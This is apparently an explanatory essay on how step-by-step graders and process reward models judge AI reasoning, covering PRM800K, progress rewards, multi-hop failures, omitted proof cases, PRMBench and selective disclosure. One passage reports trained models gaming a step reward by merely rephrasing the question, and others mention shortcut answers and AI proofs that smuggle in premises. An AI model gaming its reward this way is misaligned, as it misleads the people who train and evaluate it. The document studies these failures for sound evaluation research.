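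A chain of reasoning can make little progress even when each step is acceptable, as labellers found in the first phase of the PRM800K project. The model proposed several alternatives for each next step, and a labeller graded them. The chain then continued from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the alternatives were negative, the labeller could write a step. Chains often got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences of neutral steps", which were reasonable but made very slow progress. The labellers could see this and marked the steps neutral, but doing so did not provide a better step to continue from.

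The first phase produced about 40,000 labels, about 5% of the collection. In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions before anyone graded them, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. They no longer had to follow interminable chains, but this change did not teach the model to choose better routes. The share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% to 13.2% because the researchers now deliberately selected mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. The researchers do not report how many first-phase chains stalled.

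### Rewarding progress

If correct steps can lead nowhere, one possible repair is to reward a step for bringing the answer closer. The Monte Carlo estimate c(t) is the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, and progress is the change in that share:

progress(t) = c(t) − c(t − 1).

Suppose a model solves the bounding problem in 60% of its attempts when it starts from the question alone. Once the chain contains the replacement from the second term onward, the model has to detect that the bound is too weak and backtrack, and it succeeds in only 35% of its continuations. The replacement is valid, but its progress is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25. Starting the replacement at the fourth term instead might raise the success rate to 90%, for progress of +0.30.

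These figures are invented, but Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a real example. At one point in a solution, the model could either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by the denominators separately. Both are valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. The developers searched for tokens (words or word fragments) that sharply changed the chance of success, and trained the model to prefer those that raised it.

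*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for rewarding the change in the chance of success as well as its level. The argument concerns beam search, in which a program extends several unfinished chains at once and keeps only the best few. In the paper's example, a step in one chain lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step in another raises it by 0.20. A program that ranks chains only by the level keeps the first and drops the second, because the first started with a higher chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore score a step by the chance of success after it plus a weighted bonus for progress.

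They measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning from final answers already accounts for its progress. A very weak prover fails from almost every position and a very strong one succeeds from almost every position, so neither can be used to tell useful steps from useless ones.

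A short calculation shows why a prover can be too strong. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, a gap of 20 points. If the model's success rate on a single attempt is c, a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right has a success rate of 1 − (1 − c)^K. With four attempts, the two rates become about 34% and 76%, so the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they become about 97% and almost 100%, and the gap nearly disappears. In one of their experiments, a prover with four attempts was better than one with two or 32.

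Strong provers also produced a failure much like the stalled chains of PRM800K. Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, and the trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so each restatement received a high reward. A reward for progress, meaning the change in the prover's chance of success, would have been about zero.

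With suitable provers, the method improved final-answer accuracy on MATH for three versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Beam search guided by the combined score was over 8% more accurate than selecting among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, tested on the two smaller versions, the gain over outcome rewards was more than 6%.

### What progress does not certify

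A step can make progress without being valid. In the bounding problem, the false line "the sum equals 1.6" would raise the chance of the correct answer almost to certainty. Setlur and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that step rewards should help produce more correct answers and that a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) likewise defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix, rather than labeling the step itself as correct or incorrect. A system trained on such scores may find better routes, but its high rating of a step is no longer evidence that the step follows from the earlier ones.

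Small amounts of progress are also hard to measure. Setlur and colleagues sampled 20 continuations at each position. If the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. A true change of −0.05 would be indistinguishable from that noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.025 would take about 800 continuations both before and after the step. Training a model on hundreds of thousands of estimates, as Setlur and colleagues did, averages out some of the noise but adds the model's own errors. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which looks for single tokens that cause a sharp drop, counts a drop only if it exceeds a margin based on the variance of the estimates.

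Later work has changed what counts as a step and tied the rewards more closely to final answers. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures progress over whole attempts within a long chain. This suits a solver who tries one bound, finds it too weak and starts again, because the bonus doesn't depend on each line of the failed attempt. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM's raw scores can reward fluent chains with wrong answers. Its method corrects for the PRM's systematic bias on such chains and uses the scores only for relative comparisons. Setlur's reward remains a standard baseline, for example in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

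All of this depends on having an answer key for training. A chain that pursues the wrong question usually ends in the wrong answer, which a grader can detect by checking the key. Without a key, the grader has to compare the chain with the question directly.

### Supported steps that miss the question or the answer

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Bohao Chu and colleagues measured how often this comparison matters. They studied multi-hop question answering, in which a model has to combine facts from several passages. One of their questions asks which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned from the passages as follows:

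1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

It then answered "*Please Give*". The passages or the earlier steps support all five lines, and the lines establish that the answer is *Moonstruck*.

The study marks each response yes or no on three criteria: whether its steps are supported, whether it aligns with the question, and whether its chain of steps connects to the submitted answer (closure). Steps that only restate the question or announce a plan do not count. A response falls into the local–global gap if its steps are supported but it fails on alignment or closure.

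Chu and colleagues divide these responses into three kinds according to where they fail:

- In path deviation, the chain pursues something other than what the question asks for. A chain that compared the release dates of the two films would be an example. It would even reach the right answer, since *Moonstruck* is also the older film.
- In incomplete reasoning, the chain pursues the right target but never establishes the correct answer, for instance because it gives only Jewison's birth year.
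- In answer decoupling, the chain establishes the correct answer but the model submits a different one, as Qwen3-8B did.

The researchers drew 1,300 questions from three public collections, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Two people checked that the supplied passages supported the reference answer and no other, and a third settled disagreements. This left 866 questions. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered every question once, giving 2,598 responses.

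Two of six annotators independently graded each response. They judged the steps first, then alignment, and saw the submitted answer only when they judged closure. They saw the reference answer only after that, so knowing the outcome could not influence how they judged the steps. The two annotators agreed on at least 95% of judgements in each of these categories: single steps, alignment and closure. They agreed on whether all the steps had support for 89.9% of responses. A seventh annotator settled disagreements, which affected almost a third of the responses and were mostly about a single step.

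Of the 2,598 responses, 1,914 (73.7%) passed on all three marks and 539 had at least one unsupported step. The remaining 145 had only supported steps but failed on alignment or closure. They made up 46.3% of the 313 responses that failed on either of these, and 7.0% of all responses with only supported steps. The 145 consisted of 51 path deviations, 25 cases of incomplete reasoning and 69 of answer decoupling. In 13 of them, the submitted answer was still correct.

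The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a step, and the annotators did not grade the answer line as one. If they had graded it against the chain's own claims, it would have failed in 98 of the 145 responses, including the film example. In the other 47, the answer follows from the chain, and the fault can be found only by comparing the chain with the question. The closing step discussed in the previous section would therefore help with most of these failures, if the grader checks it against both the question and the chain.

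### Checking the links to the question and the answer

Chu and colleagues also tested whether five automatic graders could find these failures. RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore check claims against the evidence. The other two graders are not given the evidence. The alignment judge is a language model that is given the question and the chain, and the closure judge is a model that estimates whether the chain implies the submitted answer to the question. They set each grader's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 good responses, then counted the failures it caught.

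| Type of failure | Best evidence checker | Alignment judge | Closure judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation (51) | 11.8% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning (25) | 20.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Answer decoupling (69) | 10.1% | 17.4% | 56.5% |
| All gap cases (145) | 11.0% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| Unsupported steps (539) | 40.8% | 51.8% | 13.7% |

Flagging responses at random would catch about 5% of each type, so the evidence checkers do little better than chance on the gap cases. They were built to detect unsupported steps, but even the best checker finds only 40.8% of the responses that contain them.

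The two judges do much better on the failures they target, although each still misses more than half of the gap cases. The alignment judge also catches more responses with unsupported steps than any evidence checker does, even though it isn't given the evidence. About a quarter of those responses are also misaligned, but that explains only part of the result. The judge may be picking up other signs of poor reasoning, so its score isn't a pure measure of alignment.

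### Training against the gap

Chu and colleagues then tried to prevent these failures with a training method called E-Closure. It trains a model to change its reasoning when the evidence or the question changes, and to change its answer when its reasoning changes. In one of their examples, the question is which country a novel's author was born in. The passages state that Ada wrote the novel and was born in Paris, France, so the answer is France. One altered version changes her birthplace to Berlin, Germany, so the answer becomes Germany. Another keeps the same passages but asks for the city, so the answer becomes Paris.

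The model learns to write the correct chain and answer for all three versions. It also learns from comparisons between matched and mismatched pairs. Let u be the original input and z the output that belongs to it, and let u′ and z′ be the altered pair. If ℓ(z | u) is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of z given u, the training pushes both of these margins above 0.5:

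ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u) and ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′).

A margin of 0.5 means that the tokens of the right output are on average about 1.65 times as probable as those of the wrong one. A model that always gives "France" the higher probability would meet the first margin but fail the second, so requiring both prevents this shortcut. E-Closure applies both margins to three links: from the evidence to the first step it affects, from the question to the whole chain, and from the chain to the answer. It doesn't change how the model runs after training.

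The researchers built 2,852 sets of training examples and compared E-Closure with simpler methods on the same 866 questions. These are averages over the three models and three collections, with equal weight for each combination:

| Training | Correct answers | Passed on all three marks | Local–global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Imitating correct responses | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
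| Margins on whole responses | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Imitation improved the answers and steps but nearly doubled the gap. Part of the increase comes from the definition, since a response with an unsupported step cannot count toward the gap, and fixing that step may make it count. This effect can be large. On MuSiQue, the hardest collection, E-Closure training reduced Ministral-3-8B's failures on alignment or closure from 34.5% of responses to 23.4%, but its gap rate rose from 5.5% to 18.6% because most of the remaining failures now had only supported steps. Imitation also did harm, lowering the share of Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue responses that passed on both alignment and closure from 71.8% to 62.5%, even as it raised the model's accuracy from 55.3% to 70.1%.

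Attention to the question seems to be the hardest part to teach. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, removing the margins between question and chain hurt performance more than removing either of the other two. Even with full training, when the question changed, the models switched to the right chain in only 59.9% of test pairs from 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with over 94% for the other two collections.

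The tests covered small open models. Two of them had a thinking mode for reasoning at length before responding, but it was switched off. All the questions came with sufficient evidence, and screening removed a third of the original sample, including more than half of the MuSiQue questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built and checked the training examples and also graded the trained models, so a shared bias could favour methods that learn its standard for a good chain. However, people audited samples of the data and the results.

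These limits make it hard to estimate how common the gap is in stronger systems. Before any training, Qwen3-32B had a gap rate of 0.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.9% on MuSiQue, as graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 5.0% and 11.0% for Qwen3-8B. A current frontier model might therefore have almost no trouble with questions like these. Longer tasks with vaguer goals give a solver more chances to drift, but this study did not test them.

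## Omitted cases and unstated assumptions

A chain of reasoning can stay on the right question and still omit a case or premise that its conclusion needs. Step-by-step grading has trouble catching these omissions because it grades only the steps that were written down.

Suppose a chain of reasoning is meant to prove that n² + n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n. The first step covers n = 3k, where n² + n = 9k² + 3k = 3(3k² + k). The second covers n = 3k + 2, where n² + n = 9k² + 15k + 6 = 3(3k² + 5k + 2). Both results are multiples of 3, so the chain concludes that n² + n always is. But it omits the numbers of the form 3k + 1, and the claim is false for every one of them. For example, when n = 1, n² + n is 2.

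Both calculations are correct, but neither covers numbers of the form 3k + 1, such as 1. The conclusion includes those numbers, so the error is there. A grader who checks whether 3k and 3k + 2 account for every whole number will reject the conclusion, but one who checks only whether it reasonably summarizes the work above may well approve it. Testing a few examples instead could miss the error, because the claim holds for 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

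The same omission can occur in a proof of a true statement. If the chain had been about n³ − n, the two cases would again work, and so would the skipped one, because n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) is a product of three consecutive numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 3. That chain would be just as incomplete as the original, but readers could not discover the gap by finding a counterexample, because there are none.

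Sometimes the missing part is the end of the proof. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Claude models write proofs with a matching line of Lean for every sentence, and labelled each sentence by the result of checking its line in Lean. One proof was supposed to show that a sum of quadratic functions equals zero at two different points. It establishes an inequality, introduces S for a certain sum at step 19, and stops. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all accepted all 19 steps. The dataset marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect because the fault has to be assigned to some step. In this proof, that step is "let S denote the sum", which is a definition and can't be false.

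### Dividing by something that may be zero

An unstated assumption does affect a particular line, but the line can look normal. To solve x² = 3x, a student divides both sides by x and gets x = 3. Dividing by x assumes that x is not 0, so the student loses the other solution, x = 0. The remedy for the square-root chain, substituting the candidates into the original equation, doesn't help here because 3 is a solution and 0 is not among the candidates.

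Dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, and nothing in the problem rules out zero. Suppose instead that x is the side of a square in metres, and that the square's area in square metres is three times x. The equation is again x² = 3x and the student again divides by x, but this time x = 3 is the complete answer, because a square's side must be longer than zero. Hardly anyone would write that reason down. Both solutions use the same algebra and leave out the premise that x is not zero, but that premise is true only in the second problem.

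A grader can't require every premise to be stated, because all informal reasoning leaves some out. Even the correct calculation for n = 3k doesn't state that k is a whole number, that 3k² + k is therefore whole too, or how to multiply out a bracket. Readers correctly fill these in without noticing. So the grader has to work out what a step needs and then check whether the problem, an earlier step or common knowledge supplies it. The assumption that x is not zero passes this check for the square but not for the bare equation.

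A reasoning step may depend on a premise stated far from it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that translated a logic textbook into Lean and often missed assumptions the book had introduced far from where it used them. One long definition ended with a condition on when a rule may generalise from an arbitrary object. The agent left it out, and early checks did not catch the omission. The problem surfaced only when the agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can then trace which results depend on which definitions and restore the condition.

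### Planted omissions in PRMBench

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic graders notice missing conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct PRM800K solutions to include a specific kind of error. The collection has 6,216 test problems and 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories, one of which contains only alternative correct solutions that a grader should accept. Five volunteers reviewed a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

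The prerequisite sensitivity category covers solutions that lack a critical premise, assumption or necessary condition. For example, a solution might continue with the standard method where a missing condition calls for separate cases. These solutions average 12.7 steps, of which 2.5 are faulty, and the first faulty step comes around step six. The category therefore seems to consist mostly of steps that ignore a condition, like the division by x, and is weaker evidence about omitted cases that affect only the conclusion.

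Another category covers circular logic, which Song and colleagues define as a chain that returns to a step it has already made. They treat this as a form of redundancy. A chain that goes from A to C, back to A and then to B contains unnecessary steps, but it may still prove B. A grader that accepts such a detour might still reject two claims that support only each other.

The scores combine two F1 values. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For faulty steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the grader flags. The other F1 value is the same calculation for correct steps, and the overall score is

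PRMScore = w₁ × F1(faulty steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps).

The published PRMScores match weights of one half each for the scores on faulty and correct steps. About 16% of all steps are faulty, so a grader that approved everything would get 0 on faulty steps and about 91.5 on correct ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. A grader that scores in the low fifties is therefore not much better than one that approves everything.

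Song and colleagues tested 14 PRMs and 11 general language models prompted to act as graders. Three volunteers also graded 450 of the problems. The last column of the table gives the results of a newer PRM from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026), which also reads the later steps of the chain.

| Planted error | PRMs, average | Open models, average | Proprietary models, average | People | GPRM-14B |
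|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an established fact | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 84.8 | 80.3 |
| Contradicts another step | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 81.6 | 65.9 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 | 80.2 | 69.5 |
| All nine categories | 57.7 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 74.6 |

Apart from the two categories about wasted steps, missing conditions had the lowest average score in all three groups of automatic graders. For the proprietary models, they were the hardest category overall. People found them only slightly harder than the other errors. Automatic graders struggle partly because they tend to approve steps in general. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of faulty ones, while GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%.

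The best PRM in the original study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2 overall and 60.3 on missing conditions. GPRM-14B scores about six points higher on both, so missing conditions remain one of its weakest categories.

Current general models are harder to place on this scale. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the PRMBench problems to the four commercial models that had accepted the unfinished proof, but used a stricter measure, the share of problems in which a model located the first error exactly. All four scored between 47.1% and 48.6%. These scores probably understate the share of real mistakes the models catch. About a quarter of the problems contain redundant or circular steps, and the models were asked only whether each step was correct, so a model that accepted a redundant but harmless step got no credit for that problem. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 47.6% without special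 training, which suggests that the benchmark's labels now limit scores more than the models' ability does.

PRMScore is also only weakly related to how well a PRM selects correct answers. Song and colleagues had 13 PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem in four other collections, and the rank correlation between PRMScore and selection accuracy was 0.28. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but the solutions it chose were correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had a PRMScore of 65.5. Developers who judge PRMs by the final answers they select therefore have little reason to prefer one that detects more missing conditions.

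### Omissions in proofs written by AI systems

Planted errors may differ from those AI systems make on their own. *Proof or Bluff?* (Ivo Petrov and colleagues, 2025) was an early warning about models' own errors. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies showing that models trained for correct final answers often reached them by shortcuts or shallow patterns. Models have since become far better at writing proofs, and researchers now sort the remaining failures into finer categories.

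*ComBench* (2026), a collection of olympiad problems in combinatorics, distinguishes "incomplete case analysis", in which a proof omits necessary cases or treats them unevenly, from "unjustified leap", in which it asserts a crucial implication without enough justification. The distinction is useful because an unjustified leap may well reach a true conclusion, so that the proof needs only an explanation, whereas a claim may be false in an omitted case, as it was for n² + n.

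In research-level mathematics, unsupported premises seem to be the main problem, although the samples are small. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes fabricated citations, "premise smuggling", silent changes to the problem and gaps between local and global claims. Its single author audited eight AI-written proofs and attributed the failure of all eight to premise smuggling. The proofs read fluently, but everything else in them depended on a few unjustified claims.

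Referee reports from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, are compatible with this. Two or three mathematicians reviewed each proof in the project's second batch. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a benchmark, leaving out one AI system because its proofs contained so many errors. The referees found errors in 13 of the remaining 16 proofs, but only 24 distinct errors in total, an average of fewer than two per flawed proof.

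The largest count relies on labels assigned by a language model instead of experts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected 4,264 incorrect proofs, and the most common first error was an unjustified assumption, which they define as a claim that the preceding steps do not support. Before they filtered the data, this category made up 21.3% of incorrect proofs. Missing cases and side conditions were a separate category. However, when Claude Opus 5 examined 30 of the steps labeled unjustified without seeing the labels, it judged 13 of them sound. Many of these were probably correct steps that Lean had rejected for technical reasons. The true share is therefore probably lower, and the ranking is tentative.

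One proof from this collection shows how hard it can be to locate an unstated assumption. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by which of the nine primes below 26 occur an odd number of times in their factorisation, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types. Two numbers of the same type always multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 repeatedly removes pairs of numbers of the same type until at most 512 numbers are left.

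Step 6 then collects the square roots of these products and counts one root for every pair. This assumes that different pairs have different roots, but 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The proof needed a separate case for pairs that share a root. That case is easy, because if two pairs share a root r, the product of their four numbers is r⁴, which proves the theorem at once.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6. The benchmark counted this as a mistake because its label puts the first error at step 5, on the grounds that the proof doesn't justify the number of pairs there. As worded, though, the argument in step 5 appears to work, and the two models seem to have objected in the right place. This was one of 26 proofs in the 200-proof test set that all four commercial models graded differently from the labels.

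### Deciding which omissions count

Some grading schemes now assess completeness separately from the correctness of the answer. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models 382 competition problems with definite final answers and asked for full proofs as well. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first compared the final answer with the known one, then checked whether each step followed from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. A solution counted as correct only if it passed both checks, which was meant to exclude incomplete solutions and lucky answers.

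The grader uses this rule to decide what a proof may leave unstated, but people can disagree about what is standard. Petrov and colleagues note that an expert may prefer a compressed argument that would leave a student stuck. To validate the two checks, they compared the results with GPT-5.4's judgements of 200 solutions and resolved the disagreements by hand. The checks were right 93.5% of the time.

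Experts who graded proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classified errors by their consequences instead. An error is fatal if it prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient, which is the mistake in the square-root chain. An error is recoverable if a small correction or added justification would fix it without changing the main strategy. The graders recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable ones before it.

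To apply this distinction, the grader usually has to supply what is missing. A grader who can't do this can tell that something is absent, but not how much it matters. The chain about n² + n and the one about n³ − n omit the same case, but only the second can be completed. The shared square roots look like a serious gap until someone sees that they finish the proof.

A rubric can list in advance some of the parts a proof needs. Qu and colleagues trained a small model to write proofs and graded the proofs from 0 to 7, using rubrics that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. One rubric gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded, and two for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the score of certain incomplete solutions at five. A proof that never shows periodicity loses those two points even if every line in it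 is correct. But a rubric can only list the parts its writer thought of, and a proof that uses a different method may not need them all.

Different rules about omissions can change which grader scores better. The labels in LeanPRM mark any step that lacks justification. ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one verifier on their own labels and another on PRM800K. Theirs did better on four of five benchmarks, but it scored 74.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 83.0 for the other. They suspect that their verifier rejects true but unjustified steps that are acceptable under ProcessBench's rules. At three successive points in a longer training run, the number of errors reported before the first one marked by people rose from 158 to 236 and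 then 379. This fits their explanation, but they have not checked whether those early reports were reasonable.

### Asking for premises and lists of cases

Asking the solver to write out premises and cases lets the grader check claims that would otherwise go unstated, as with the closing step in a proof by cases. If the chain about n² + n began with a list of remainders, the grader would see that 1 was missing. If the student has to write "x is not zero" before dividing, the grader can see that nothing supports it.

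A program, even one simpler than Lean, can do part of this check if the premises are fully explicit. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models write proofs in a simple formal language, and a checker rejects any step that uses a formula the proof has neither assumed nor derived. As with Lean, someone still has to judge the premises.

For ordinary prose, a grader's instructions can have a similar aim. Under one of twelve prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the grading model must pretend to know little mathematics, demand justification for every non-trivial claim, and not fill gaps itself. Knowledgeable graders may otherwise supply a missing argument without noticing and give the solver credit for it.

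Stating every case and assumption can make a proof much longer. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions, for example, give 1,024 combinations. Solvers normally avoid listing them all by treating similar cases together, but someone then has to check that the cases really are similar. A longer proof also doesn't necessarily contain more content. Petrov and colleagues had a model shorten proofs as far as it could without changing their logic, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Asking for the premises that could plausibly fail, such as a divisor being nonzero, makes more sense than asking for more detail everywhere.

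Strict graders also raise false alarms. One checker of research proofs rejected valid ones because they left ordinary conventions unstated. A list of expected cases can also cause false alarms if it is taken from a reference proof that covers more than the theorem. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer reference proof that also dealt with cubes, and had reported the cube case as missing. The theorem did not include that case, and the AI had proved the theorem as stated.

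## True statements that add up to a misleading argument

A grader can find a missing remainder or an unproved case by working from the problem, but writers can also omit facts that only they know. By choosing which of these facts to mention, they can lead readers to a false belief without stating anything false.

Suppose a company runs twenty trials of a treatment that does nothing. Each trial compares treated patients with untreated ones, using a test that has a 5% chance of finding a benefit where there is none. On average one trial in the twenty will find a benefit (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Here exactly one does, and the company reports it:

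1. We randomly assigned 200 patients to the treatment or a placebo.
2. The treated patients recovered two days sooner on average.
3. If the treatment had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in fewer than 5% of such trials.

A grader with that trial's full records would confirm all three lines. If the report also claimed that the treatment works, a strict grader could object that one trial doesn't prove it. But the report stops at line 3, and many readers will draw that conclusion themselves.

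How confident readers should be that the treatment works depends on what they know about the other nineteen trials. Suppose they start with even odds that it works, and that a trial would detect a working treatment 80% of the time. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't (0.80 against 0.05), so a reader who thinks there was only one trial should be about 94% confident. Another reader knows that the company ran twenty trials and would publish one success if it had any. At least one success was almost certain if the treatment works, but there was also a 64% chance of one if it doesn't, so her confidence should rise only to 61%. A reader who sees all twenty results should conclude that the treatment is useless, because a working one would have succeeded in about sixteen trials.

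To show that the report is misleading, a grader has to find out how many trials there were and what the others found. The three lines don't include that information, so the grader needs a record that the company doesn't control, such as a public register in which researchers enter every trial before it starts.

### Hints, shifting words and circular support

A speaker can also hint at a conclusion without stating it. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a negotiator who expects sales to be flat next year. When the other side asks about next year, he replies, truthfully, that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years. To a step grader, the reply is true and apparently relevant.

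Here the grader only needs to check whether the reply answers the question. This is the alignment check from the study of film directors and birth dates, and it requires only the text. But if the negotiator volunteers the same remark, there is no question to compare it with, so the grader has to work out what a listener will conclude and find out whether that conclusion is true.

A word that changes meaning between steps causes a different problem. The change is fairly easy to spot when the letter k stands for two different numbers, as in an earlier example, but harder to spot in ordinary prose. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an argument about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. According to the argument, when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

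If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because the ice sinks until it displaces as much water as the ice and air did together. But the total displacement hasn't changed, so nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but that displacement doesn't increase. A grader who gives each step its most charitable reading will approve both steps. A grader can catch the error by applying one definition to every step, which requires the whole chain but no outside facts.

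Circular support can also consist of accurate statements. Imagine a memo that says a newspaper has reported a phone's battery overheating, and that a consumer website lists the same fault. A grader who opens both pages will find that the memo describes them correctly. But the newspaper's only source is the website, and the website's only source is the newspaper, so the two reports provide no independent evidence of the fault. To discover this, the grader has to check whether the sources lead back to something independent, such as a test of the battery. If the reasoning chain includes every link, a grader can find the loop from the text alone, although automatic graders still did poorly on PRMBench's circular chains. If links are missing, the grader has to follow the sources.

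### When silence gives the speaker away

Economists have studied selective evidence under the rule that a speaker may withhold facts but may not state false ones, which resembles step grading. The best-known result from this work favours the listener.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller can stay silent or say something true but vague, such as "at least six". Buyers should take this to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. By the same reasoning, silence means the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

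Suppose a treatment is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to a buyer, with equal probability. The company that makes it can prove its value or stay silent, and buyers pay what they expect the treatment to be worth. If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 1.5. A company whose treatment is worth 2 or 3 would do better by showing its proof. Once those companies do, buyers know that a silent company's treatment is worth 0 or 1, and they pay only 0.5 for it. The company whose treatment is worth 1 then does better by showing its proof too. Only the company with a worthless treatment has nothing to gain by showing its proof, so buyers can infer that a silent company's treatment is worthless.

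Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version with a short argument about averages. A salesman has N pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but misreport none. Let θ be the product's quality, x the full data and r(x) what he chooses to report. He would never choose a report that left the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would, because he could always disclose everything. So for every x,

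E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)],

where the left side is the estimate from the full data and the right side is the buyer's estimate from the report. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, which means that both sides have the same average, E[θ]. If the right side were ever larger, it would have to be smaller somewhere else, and it never is. The two sides are therefore equal, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

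This means that the company would gain nothing by hiding the failures among its twenty trials. A buyer who knew that all twenty results existed, and that the company could easily show them, would assume that any missing result was a failure.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N items. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The reader whose confidence rose to 61% is in roughly this position. She knows that the successful trial is the best of twenty, so it doesn't fool her, but she learns much less from it than she would from all twenty.

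### What the listener has to know

All of this assumes that the listener knows what the speaker could have disclosed. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom mentions that the salesman might instead have a number of items that the buyer can't verify, but he doesn't explore that case.

Now suppose that the four possible values are the same but only half of the companies have proof, regardless of how good their treatments are. The others can't prove that they have none. Out of eight typical companies, four have no proof, and their treatments are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other four have proof of the same four values. If those with proof of 2 or 3 show it and those with proof of 0 or 1 stay silent, six companies are silent. Their treatments are worth 7 in total, so buyers pay 7/6, or about 1.17, for a treatment from a silent company.

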